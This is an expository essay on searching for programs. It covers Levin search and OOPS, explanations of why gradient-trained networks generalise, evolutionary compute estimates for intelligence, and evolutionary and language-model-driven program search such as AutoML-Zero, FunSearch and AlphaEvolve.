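A better language can shorten a search, as the ant's new instructions did. *The New AI* gives Levin's bound in a more general form, in which a program with probability P(p) takes up to about 1/P(p) times its own running time to find. A designer can therefore shorten the search by making the right program more likely from the start. In theory, switching languages changes the search time by at most a constant factor, because a translator lets a program written in one language run in another, but in practice that factor can make the difference between a search that takes seconds and one that takes longer than the age of the universe.

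Mohsenvand (2026) gives an example in *Attention at Absolute Zero*. The task is to arrange a sorted list as a tree that minimizes the average number of steps per lookup, given how often each item is looked up. The textbook method finds the best tree for every short stretch of the list, then combines these into trees for longer stretches. A network trained by gradient descent on the answers alone did not learn this method. Even when Mohsenvand built much of the method into the network and trained it to learn only the rest, accuracy reached only about 75%.

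Mohsenvand then wrote a small language in which every program fills in one or two tables by repeatedly combining shorter stretches into longer ones. The programs differ in details such as which numbers a table starts with and what to add at each step. A computer ran all 219,672 of them on 200 training inputs. Six gave the right answer every time, and all six were the same program written in different ways. They also got all 66,560 answers right in the official test. The search took three seconds on one processor. In a larger language with 1,357,824 programs, it took 18 seconds, and again only one method fitted.

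In bits, finding one of six programs among 219,672 is a target of about 15 bits, which is easier than the ant. In an ordinary programming language, the same method might take 200 characters, and there are 2^1400 strings of that length. The small language removed nearly all of this search before the computer started. Mohsenvand says plainly that the language was written by someone who knew the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a search could find the method without that knowledge. It does show that 200 small examples are enough to pick out the right program from this set. A related problem, choosing the best order in which to multiply a chain of matrices, lies outside the language because it needs a product of three numbers, so no amount of searching there would solve it. (The work is a preprint by a single author, who had AI systems write the code and draft the text.)

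The test was also unusually easy to run. The correct answers were already on file, and the computer took about 14 millionths of a second per candidate on average. A search for a conversation program has neither a small language known to contain the answer nor such an easy test.

### Building on earlier solutions

If nobody knows the right language in advance, a search might build one as it goes. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) tries to do this by solving a series of tasks and storing every solution. A later program can call a stored solution as a single step, or copy it and edit the copy, which can make the search much faster. If a new task needs a 60-bit program, but 40 of those bits are already stored and a 10-bit instruction can call them, the search only has to find that instruction and the other 20 bits. The factor then falls from 2^60 to 2^30.

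Old solutions may also be useless for a new task, so OOPS divides its time between two searches. One tests only programs that begin with the latest solution, and only on the new task, since these programs already solve the earlier ones. The other tests all programs on every task so far. At worst, OOPS spends about half its time on the search that doesn't help. Both searches limit each program's running time in proportion to its probability, as in Levin search. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come next.

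Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. OOPS first spent about 0.3 days on a personal computer finding a program for a simpler task, printing n ones followed by n twos. This program was recursive, meaning that it solved the problem by calling itself on a smaller version. Within a few more days, OOPS used parts of it to find a program that solves the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30.

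This is impressive for a search through programs, but Schmidhuber had helped it a good deal. He included instructions made for the puzzle in the starting language, and chose a first task that taught the trick needed for the second. Minsky had called for this kind of preparation, a series of problems in which each can be solved in reasonable time with the methods learned from earlier ones. Nobody has written down such a series leading from printing ones and twos to holding a conversation. Minsky saw only two alternatives: giving the machine advanced resources at the start, or exploring on the scale of organic evolution.

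## Why does gradient descent find useful programs at all?

Minsky distrusted hill-climbing because a small change to a program usually does either nothing or a great deal. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly complained that changing a single bit can have the most drastic consequences, a remark the mathematician Daniel Murfet quotes in his note *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (dmurfet, 2018). In a neural network, however, changing a weight slightly usually changes the output only slightly, so a searcher can tell whether the change helped.

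That explains how training can make progress, but not why it tends to end in a program that also works on new inputs. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples but fail on everything else.

### The slope in every direction at once

Suppose we train the subtraction version of the toy network from the first section to compute distance instead. For inputs 4 and 7, its two neurons produce 0 and 3, and the network outputs −3, but the right answer is 3. The squared-error loss is therefore 6 × 6 = 36.

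Backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, working backwards from the output. A small increase in the output lowers the loss by about 12 times as much, so the slope there is −12. The slope for each output weight is −12 times the activation that the weight multiplies, which gives −12 × 0 = 0 and −12 × 3 = −36. The second neuron's output weight is −1, so the slope for its activation is −12 × −1 = 12. Multiplying that by the neuron's inputs, 4 and 7, gives slopes of 48 and 84 for its incoming weights. The first neuron is off, so its incoming weights have slopes of 0.

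If gradient descent now subtracts a thousandth of each slope from its weight, the loss falls from 36 to about 26.4. The slopes describe how the loss changes only near the current weights. A step ten times as large would instead switch off the second neuron for this input, making the output 0. The loss would then be only 9, but all six slopes would be zero, so further steps on this example would not change the weights.

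A searcher could find the same slopes by changing one weight at a time and running the network again. This takes seven runs for six weights, and roughly n runs for n weights. Backpropagation is far cheaper. On the way forward, the network does about one multiplication per weight. On the way back, it does about two, one for the weight's own slope and one to carry the slope to the previous layer. The whole calculation therefore costs about as much as three runs, however many weights there are. For a model with a hundred billion weights, separate trials would need about a hundred billion runs for every step. (In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, a variant called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.)

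Andrej Karpathy's essay "Software 2.0" (November 2017), which Murfet quotes, describes training as a search in program space. Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, wrote that networks restrict this search to a continuous part of that space, where backpropagation makes it "(somewhat surprisingly) efficient".

### Why doesn't the network just memorise?

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that a network can fit its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. They trained networks on a standard set of photographs with random labels, and the networks reached zero error on those photographs. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks could fit them only by memorising them. Yet the same kinds of networks classify new photographs well when trained on the true labels. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis starts from this experiment in his lecture slides, *Inductive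 bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (2025), and asks why networks learn when they could just memorise.

Gradient descent may find useful programs because the route it takes tends to lead to them. Or most of the weight settings that fit the examples may be good ones, in which case almost any search would work. Researchers can separate these explanations by studying random weights instead of weights found by gradient descent.

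Suppose a single neuron has two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if ax + by + c is above zero. If a, b and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Sixteen of them give the same answer whatever the inputs are. The other eleven each produce a different function. No setting produces the three other functions of x and y, which include "exactly one of the inputs is 1". Random weights therefore heavily favour functions whose output never changes.

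*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar bias in larger networks. One network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If random weights produced them all equally often, nobody would expect to see the same one twice. But some functions appeared many times, and these were simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten their lists of 128 answers.

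According to the theory behind this result, if random inputs to a simple process favour some outputs, the probability of an output falls exponentially with its complexity. The theory doesn't prove that any particular process has such a bias, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues had to measure it. The pattern resembles the weights of Solomonoff induction, which halve with every extra bit of program length.

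This describes weights before training, and training might still favor different functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues trained the same network many times from different random starts and recorded each trained network's answers on a set of test examples. The frequency of each set of answers closely matched the probability that random weights would give those answers, counting only random weights that fit the training examples. They concluded that the architecture mostly determines which function training finds, and that the details of gradient descent matter less. But measuring that probability directly would require too many random samples, so they estimated it with an approximation that is exact only for extremely wide networks.

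A bias towards simplicity can also be too weak or too strong. A commentary from the University of Oxford notes that Occam's razor comes in many versions and that researchers did not know which one networks follow. Mingard, Louis and colleagues studied this question in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They kept a network's architecture but changed the spread of its random initial weights, which weakened the bias, and the trained networks then did worse on simple tasks. They argue that the usual bias is about strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions. There are about twice as many functions with 21-bit descriptions as with 20-bit ones, so unless each is about half as likely, training will usually produce a complex function simply because there are more of them. On this account, networks find useful programs because of their architecture, their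 starting weights and the fairly simple patterns in real data.

### Training by guess and check

The most direct test is to train a network without using gradients, as Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). Their simplest method picks random values for all the weights, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and starts again if it doesn't. The networks it found did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

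Random guessing works only for very small training sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no label right, fitting 20 labels would take about a million guesses, and fitting 40 would take about a trillion. Chiang and colleagues therefore compared the methods on a handful of examples. Their result shows that networks can generalise without gradient descent in that setting.

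The result may not hold for networks of every shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies a simplified model in which the layers are little more than matrices multiplied together. In this model, guess-and-check provably generalises worse as the layers get wider and better as more layers are added. So even in a simple model, how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation depends on the network's shape.

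### Why good settings can outnumber bad ones

There is a counting argument for why guess-and-check can work. It applies when a small network could produce the right answers and the network being trained is much larger. Suppose the small network has 10 layers of 10 neurons, and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, with about 10 million weights.

We can make the large network compute the right function by building the small one inside it. To do this, we fix every weight leading into the 10 chosen neurons in each layer, setting those from unused neurons to zero. That is 10 neurons × 1,000 inputs × 10 layers, or about 100,000 weights. The other 99% of the weights can take any value because they don't affect the output. At 16 bits per weight, at least one in 2^1,600,000 settings of the large network therefore computes the right function.

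A setting is bad if it gets at least 10% of new cases wrong. The chance that a bad setting gets n random examples right is at most 0.9^n, which is about one in 2^1,672,000 for 11 million examples. Among the settings that fit all the examples, the good ones then outnumber the bad ones by a factor of about 2^72,000, so choosing one of these at random is almost certain to give a good one.

A cruder argument would require about a billion examples, enough to rule out every bad setting of the large network, however rare. Counting how many settings compute the good function reduces this to about ten million.

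Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) gave this argument for weights with a limited number of possible values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights, where holding a weight at exactly zero has no chance of happening at random. They had to show that the small network's behaviour survives slight changes in its weights. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, their bound on the share of new cases the network gets wrong is

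w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithms. A further theorem covers the case where some of the training labels are wrong.

These are upper bounds, and networks often generalise from far fewer examples than the bounds require. Madhow and Wang also say that nobody could carry out their random choice in practice. But the argument does establish that a search with no preference for simplicity can end in a simple function, as long as the data have a simple explanation.

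### What singular learning theory adds

In the counting argument, a weight is either free or fixed. Most weights in a real network are somewhere in between, because the network tolerates changes in some directions better than in others. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with these intermediate cases.

Suppose someone draws weights at random and gives each setting credit according to how well it fits n examples. The theory asks which region of the weight space collects the most credit. Each region has a free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of its total credit, so the region with the lowest F wins. The main formula is approximately

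F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region. The second term is larger when a smaller volume of settings around that point has nearly as low a loss. With n examples, a setting gets almost no weight if its average loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n. If the volume of the remaining settings shrinks in proportion to (1/n)^λ as n grows, its negative logarithm is λ log n, up to a constant. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, therefore measures how quickly that volume shrinks as the allowed excess loss falls.

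For example, suppose the loss is w², where w is a single weight. The loss stays below 0.01 when w is between −0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the limit on the loss a hundredfold, to 0.0001, shrinks this range to a tenth of its width, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, lowering the limit by the same factor shrinks the range to about a third, so λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

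When every weight has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of weights. The distance network has six weights, but doubling the incoming weights of either of its two neurons and halving that neuron's outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. That leaves four independent directions in which changing the weights changes the output, so λ is 2 rather than 3.

The formula predicts a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In an invented example, one region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the less accurate region wins easily, because its higher loss adds a penalty of 10 while the other region's higher λ adds about 276. Above about 43,000 examples, the more accurate region wins, so more data can justify a more complicated solution.

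The theory is about random draws, but gradient descent doesn't draw at random. In a January 2026 post, *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman suggests how the same flatness could affect descent. If moving in some direction doesn't change what the network computes, the slope in that direction is zero, so nothing pushes descent back out of such a place. Furman also warns that equating a low λ with simplicity needs a separate argument.

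### Is deep learning a search for simple programs?

Furman mainly argues that deep learning succeeds because it performs a practical version of Solomonoff induction, searching for simple programs that explain the data. He doesn't claim to have invented the idea, and says that many researchers hold it but haven't gathered the evidence in one place. He uses "program" to mean a computation built from small pieces, each of which uses only a few inputs. A lookup table doesn't qualify because it takes in the whole input at once.

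His direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have partly or fully decoded, including one that learned a trigonometric method for modular addition. He concedes that such clear cases are rare, so he also relies on indirect evidence.

One piece of that evidence concerns the size of networks. A theorem from 1989 gives the number of parameters that any continuous method needs to approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε. It is at least about

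ε^(−d/r)

where r measures how smooth the functions are. With an error of 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs need about 100,000 parameters. A picture with a million dots would need about 10^500,000. Networks classify such pictures with vastly fewer weights, so the functions people care about must have some special structure. Furman thinks this structure is that they break down into steps. Other theorems support him by describing functions that a deep network can compute with a modest number of weights and a shallow one only with exponentially many, and these functions tend to be ones built step by step.

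He also points to the experiment with random labels. If training favours simple programs, it will find a short rule when the labels follow one and memorise the labels when they don't. When networks with different architectures are trained on the same images, a simple formula can often translate one network's internal activations into another's. That would make sense if the networks were all approaching a small set of good programs.

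All of this fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. Furman himself names two gaps. First, programs are discrete and weights are continuous. If the weights change gradually from one program to another with an extra subroutine, there is no obvious point at which the subroutine appears, so researchers don't yet have a precise definition of the program a network has learned. Second, every known method of searching for the simplest program takes exponential time, and gradient descent doesn't. He speculates that simple programs lie on downhill paths to more complicated ones, so that training builds a program up in stages without searching the whole space.

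In the comments under the post, Artemy objects that all networks with the same architecture are equally long as programs, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish between them. He thinks Furman is really talking about simple functions. A lookup table and a trigonometric method do equally well on new inputs if they compute the same function.

Furman replies that there is a level between the weights and the function, which he calls the effective program. For example, a network with many dead neurons works like a smaller network. Two networks can compute the same function but have different gradients, so further training will change them in different ways. The two positions seem compatible. The function determines how well a finished network performs, and the way the network computes it affects what further training can produce.

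Artemy also asks whether the hypothesis means that the chance of training finding a function is the chance that random weights compute it. Furman guesses that this could be about 80% of the explanation, but he thinks it can't be all of it because of functions built from ciphers, like the ones Kearns and Valiant used. Such a function fits easily into the weights of a large network, so random weights have some chance of computing it, and a learner with unlimited computing time could identify it from examples. But gradient descent would practically never find it, since that would mean breaking the cipher.

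Artemy raises another doubt that is harder to answer. If networks come with a general bias toward simplicity, it is odd that the choice of architecture matters so much, or that adding altered copies of the training images helps. Both suggest that networks also need assumptions suited to the task. Another commenter points out that simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, a problem that also affects AIXI.

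A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis, by contrast, wondered who would disagree with the hypothesis. He expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, though not the simplest, and to be about as modular as living things, with much "crazy coupling and fragility". If he is right, people may be unable to read the programs that networks find even if the hypothesis is true.

### A physics of training

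*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is also optimistic, but it proposes a different kind of theory, called learning mechanics by analogy with physics. A theory of gases predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule, and learning mechanics is meant to predict the overall course of training without tracking each weight.

They argue that researchers know the exact rule by which the weights change and can record the whole process, so the obstacle is complexity. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and simple laws that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data. They prefer accurate predictions of typical cases to guarantees about the worst case.

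Furman and Simon's group could both be right, because they are trying to explain different things. A mature learning mechanics might predict how low the loss will go without identifying the procedure the network uses to get there. Simon and colleagues leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. Their theory is also largely a plan. They concede that developers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

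### Where the slope gives no help

Some simple programs are nearly impossible to find by gradient descent. The best-known example is parity, where the input is a row of n bits and the answer is whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions is odd. Small networks can compute parity, so the difficulty is in finding the weights.

Suppose the hidden positions are the first three of 50, and a searcher guesses the first two. That guess gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, no better than chance, and so does every other wrong guess, however close it is. This is Minsky's flat mesa, with 2^50 possible guesses. Yet the examples contain enough information to find the positions. If they have no errors, ordinary linear algebra can do it with slightly more than 50 examples.

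When the answer depends on only k of the n positions, training works, but slowly. A commenter on Furman's post cites work showing that a simple network needs close to n^k steps. For n = 50, that is about 125,000 steps when k = 3 and about 10^17 when k = 10. The slopes contain some information about which positions matter, but it shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The same commenter recalls an experiment in which a network had to classify k simple images and report only the parity of the results. Training stopped working at around four images. When the experimenters also supplied the answer for each image, training worked with up to 20. Furman agrees that parity is easy for an ideal learner and hard for gradient descent, and adds that what a network learns early can change what it can learn later. Language may be easier partly because partial knowledge improves prediction. For example, a model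 that has learned only which words are common predicts text better than chance.

Gradient descent also struggles with programs that make discrete choices. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (Sheneman, 2026) gives the example of a program that multiplies x by one number if x is less than α and by another otherwise. Suppose α is 3 and the training inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 8. Moving α to 3.1 changes none of the outputs, so the slope of the loss with respect to α is zero. Gradient descent can adjust the two multipliers but can't learn α.

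Alexander Gaunt and colleagues at Microsoft tested this kind of search in 2016 with a system called TerpreT. A user describes a program-finding problem once, and TerpreT runs several methods on it. One method replaces each discrete choice with a mixture of the options and uses gradient descent to adjust the proportions. It did worse than methods that solve logical constraints directly. Murfet called their paper a sober look at the field, and ten years later Sheneman still describes gradient descent over discrete structure as "notoriously hard".

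Sheneman's own solution is to have a language model propose the structure of a program and then use gradient descent to fit the numbers in it. On data about batteries losing capacity, this search found a program in which the decline suddenly speeds up, as it does in real batteries. The program forecast from early data better than formulas written by hand. Gradient descent also contributes indirectly to the discrete structure, because it trained the language model that writes the programs.

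### Guessing near a trained network

Guess-and-check is hopeless for finding a large language model from scratch. In 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio wrote that random guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm". Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that random guessing becomes reasonable after a model's main training.

Researchers took language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and added a small random number to every weight. Then they measured how often this improved the model's score on a task by at least a given margin. Improvements were rare for small models, but the share of random changes that helped rose steadily with model size, for several margins. Most of the improved versions were specialists, which did better on one task and worse on others.

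Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They make many random changes to a model's weights (5,000 in one test on a model with 7 billion weights), keep the versions that score best on some training problems, and combine their answers by vote. With 50 versions voting, the method mostly matched or beat standard ways of refining a model with the same amount of training computation, for models of up to 8 billion weights. Answering a question this way takes 50 times as much computation as using one model, although they show that a single model can learn to imitate the vote. They warn that part of the gain comes from better formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

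To see where the improvements come from, they trained a small network to continue curves and tested it on a straight line. Without prior training, random changes to the weights barely changed the shape of its predictions. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, random changes produced many different plausible continuations, some of them very close to the line. A network trained only on lines already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so trying random changes gave no further improvement. Training on varied examples thus seems to move the weights close to many useful programs.

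In these results, gradient descent does the hard part by reaching such a region, after which the choice of search method matters much less. But this depends on the behaviour one is looking for. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the experiment on 18 models, with 300 random changes to each, and tests the 20 best on new problems. On school mathematics problems, the search found improved versions of 12 of the models. It succeeded more often for behaviours that a wide range of nearby weights can produce, and for the three behaviours with the narrowest range it found no improved version of any model.

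## How far does variation and selection get, in nature and in machines?

Unlike gradient descent, biological evolution doesn't need a slope to follow. Organisms copy their genes with random errors, and the versions that leave more offspring become more common. Evolution is the only search we know of that has produced general intelligence without a designer, so people have used it to estimate how much search is needed to produce intelligence.

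### What evolution's search cost

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. One of her estimates, the "evolution anchor", adds up the computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans:

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

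The animals are mostly nematodes, tiny worms. Cotra thinks our average ancestor was about their size, and between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she assumes 10,000 arithmetic operations per second for each worm. For the time, she uses the roughly 600 million years since neurons appeared, rounded down. For comparison, the largest training run of 2019, by Cotra's reckoning, was for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar and took about 10^23 operations.

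The worm population alone is uncertain by a factor of 100, but the choice of what to count matters more. Simulating the genes of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons, which would raise the total. An engineer could use smaller populations and a less noisy measure of fitness, which would lower it. Cotra allows for errors of about five orders of magnitude. She also says she spent the least time on this estimate, and gives it a weight of only 10% in her final forecast.

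*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes a physical upper bound on the computation evolution could have used, found by dividing the energy Earth has received from the Sun by the least energy a computation can use. Over 10^16 seconds, this gives roughly 10^54 single-bit operations, so the bound rules out very little.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had based their estimate on neurons rather than worms. They put about 10^24 neurons in the world's insects, raised the figure to 10^25 to include all other animals, and imagined a simulation that runs a billion years of evolution in one year. It would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 in total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters.

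Shulman and Bostrom also point out that evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Much of its selection acted on things like immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They say that avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. Saving 25 would reduce Cotra's 10^41 operations to 10^16, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a day. That is surely too few, since people have run far larger searches without finding a mind. Saving five would leave 10^36, or 10 trillion times as many as in AlphaStar's training run.

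### Observers exist only where the search succeeded

Cotra's figure estimates the computation used in one successful search, the evolution of human intelligence. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) disputes how she reached that figure, but accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. Shulman and Bostrom question that assumption.

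Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. We therefore can't infer from evolution's success on Earth how often the search fails elsewhere. If it succeeds on only one planet in a million, the expected number of operations per success is 10^47 rather than 10^41.

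One reply is the Self-Indication Assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. If we start out undecided between intelligence evolving on most planets with life and on only one in 10^1000, the rule makes the first hypothesis 10^1000 times likelier than the second. Many people find this suspicious because it settles the matter almost without evidence. The rule would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that any chance at all.

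Under the rival rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. The fact that we evolved is then no evidence either way, because every observer evolved. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that other facts are still evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and so did crows. Observers aren't guaranteed to find clever animals outside their own line of descent, so the path from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Evolution could still have needed luck earlier, since nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, or later, in getting from a crow's intelligence to a human's.

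Timing gives a second clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explains with locks. Suppose people have an hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even a lock that takes a million years on average will have taken them less than an hour. In successful runs, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, and about that much time is left over at the end. The leftover time is therefore a clue to how many hard locks there were.

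Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows as t^n, so if there were seven, only about (4.5/5.6)^7, or a fifth, of the planets that completed them all while habitable would have finished as early as ours. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. But the timing doesn't limit how improbable each step is, so a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would fit it just as well as a less improbable one.

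There may also have been no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that humans arrived late because the planet took billions of years to become habitable for complex life, and each new stage started once conditions allowed it. They don't claim to have refuted the older model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* argues that the older model is still attractive, partly because it is the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of other intelligent life.

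Given the evidence, I think Cotra's 10^41 is a reasonable guess for evolution from worms to crows, but a much shakier one for evolution as a whole. If the first neurons were the hard part, that should matter somewhat less for engineers, who already have neurons to copy.

### Baum's argument from the small genome

The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it fits into 750 megabytes. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections, far too many for the genome to specify individually. The genome must contain a short set of instructions for growing a brain that can learn.

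The computer scientist Eric Baum thinks this shortness explains how evolution could succeed. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum, 2008), he contrasts the genome with an engineer's specification of a limb, which might list the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately. A change to one bone would then ruin the limb unless matching changes occurred in the other three lists. In a real embryo, the bones grow, muscle cells attach to the bones they reach, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen, so if a mutation lengthens a bone, the other tissues adapt to it.

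A large share of random mutations therefore produce something that works in an interesting way. For instance, changing one letter of DNA can give a fly an extra pair of wings. Evolution searches a space where many neighbouring programs make sense, somewhat like the good foragers, which were one change apart.

Evolution could not have succeeded by brute force. Baum put the number of creatures that have ever lived at 10^30 to 10^40 in a 2004 book, and at about 10^44 in the later paper. Even 10^44 blind tries could be expected to find a target of only about 146 bits, the length of 18 characters of text, whereas the genome has six billion bits. Most of those bits may have nothing to do with the brain, but the gap is still huge.

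Baum also argues that a short program that solves a vast number of problems has to capture what they have in common, so it will cope with new ones. This resembles the simplicity bias of neural networks and is equally hard to prove. A small genome isn't enough to make the search easy, since Levin search can't reach even a 100-bit program. The genome's organisation matters more than its size, and nobody knows how to write one like it. Cotra estimated that training a system with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes might take about 3 × 10^33 operations, some 30 million times fewer than evolution used. But she doubted that researchers could design such a system without learning much more about how genes build brains.

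Baum concluded that simulating evolution directly and writing a mind by hand were both hopeless. He added that the compact code evolution found may be inherently hard to understand. He proposed that people break a problem into meaningful pieces and let automatic searches write the code for each.

### Rewarding the steps along the way

Researchers can watch small programs evolve, though they can't rerun the history of life. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported such experiments in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Their programs, called digital organisms, run in a simulated world named Avida. The first one had 50 instructions of 26 possible kinds and could only copy itself, with occasional errors. A program that performs a logical operation on two 32-bit numbers gets extra running time, so it copies itself faster.

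The hardest of the nine rewarded operations was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever the two numbers have the same bit. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write has 19 instructions. There are 26^19 programs of that length, or about 8 × 10^26.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations earned a reward. In further runs, the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler operations, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, so no particular simpler operation had to be rewarded. But EQU never evolved in the 50 populations where it alone earned a reward.

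In one population that the researchers followed closely, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the lineage that led to it. Of those changes, 45 helped, 48 made no difference and 18 did harm. The change just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change after EQU had appeared, EQU disappeared, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

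These experiments depend on how the researchers graded the rewards. They doubled the reward for each extra step an operation needed, which gave the population a series of intermediate rewards leading to harder operations. The ants on the Santa Fe trail had no such series leading to a complete solution.

### Evolving a program that learns

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) took on a harder task, searching for a learning algorithm built from operations that people typically learn by high school. Each candidate has three parts: one sets up its memory, one makes a prediction, and one then uses the right answer to change the memory.

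They first measured how rare good candidates were by generating programs at random. On the easiest task, fitting a straight-line relationship between numbers, about one program in 10^7 did better than the standard method, a target of about 23 bits. On other tasks that they also call trivial, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, or 40 bits. These figures overstate how well random search works, because the researchers allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each part.

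The evolutionary search keeps a few hundred programs, picks ten at random, copies the best of the ten with a random change, and throws out the oldest program. It was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew quickly as the tasks got harder.

One experiment tested evolved programs on data from small neural networks with hidden weights. When all the data came from a single network, evolution found a program with the right weights written into it. When the data came from many networks with different weights, memorising no longer worked, and evolution found a program that learns the weights by backpropagation.

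With far more operations available and 10,000 processes running for about five days, the search produced a program that could tell pairs of objects apart in small photographs with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network. That is an achievement for a search that began with empty programs, though good image classifiers could already do far better than both. The search could test thousands of programs per second on each processor core, so it may have tested about 10^13 in all.

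### A language model as the source of variation

Most random changes to ordinary code break it. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that a programmer might try, and most systems that now search for programs use one instead of random mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes such a system as a generator, which is the language model, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies.

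The search begins with a person, who writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and a second program that scores any attempt. The system puts the first program into a database. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks some of the better programs from the database and puts them into a prompt, along with the description of the problem.
2. The language model writes a changed version.
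3. The computer runs the new code, and the scoring program checks that it is correct and gives it a score.
4. If the new program scores well enough, the system adds it to the database.

If the system kept only the top-scoring programs, the database would soon fill up with near copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists two remedies. The system can run several separate populations, called islands, or it can group programs by a property such as length and keep the best in each group, so that short programs don't compete with long ones.

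The language model itself need not change during any of this, so the whole search takes place in a space of readable programs.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024, made the method well known. One of its problems resembles the card game Set. Each card has eight properties with three possible values each, which gives 6,561 cards. The aim is to collect as many as possible without any three forming a "line", which means that for every property the three cards are all the same or all different. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranks the cards, and a fixed program then goes through them in that order and keeps each card that doesn't complete a line. The best function led to a collection of 512 cards, and the previous largest known had 496.

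AlphaEvolve, which the same company announced in 2025, can change whole files of code instead of one short function. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, which can also be applied repeatedly to larger grids. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's practical uses, including circuit design and scheduling work in data centres. Google says AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers on average 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide.

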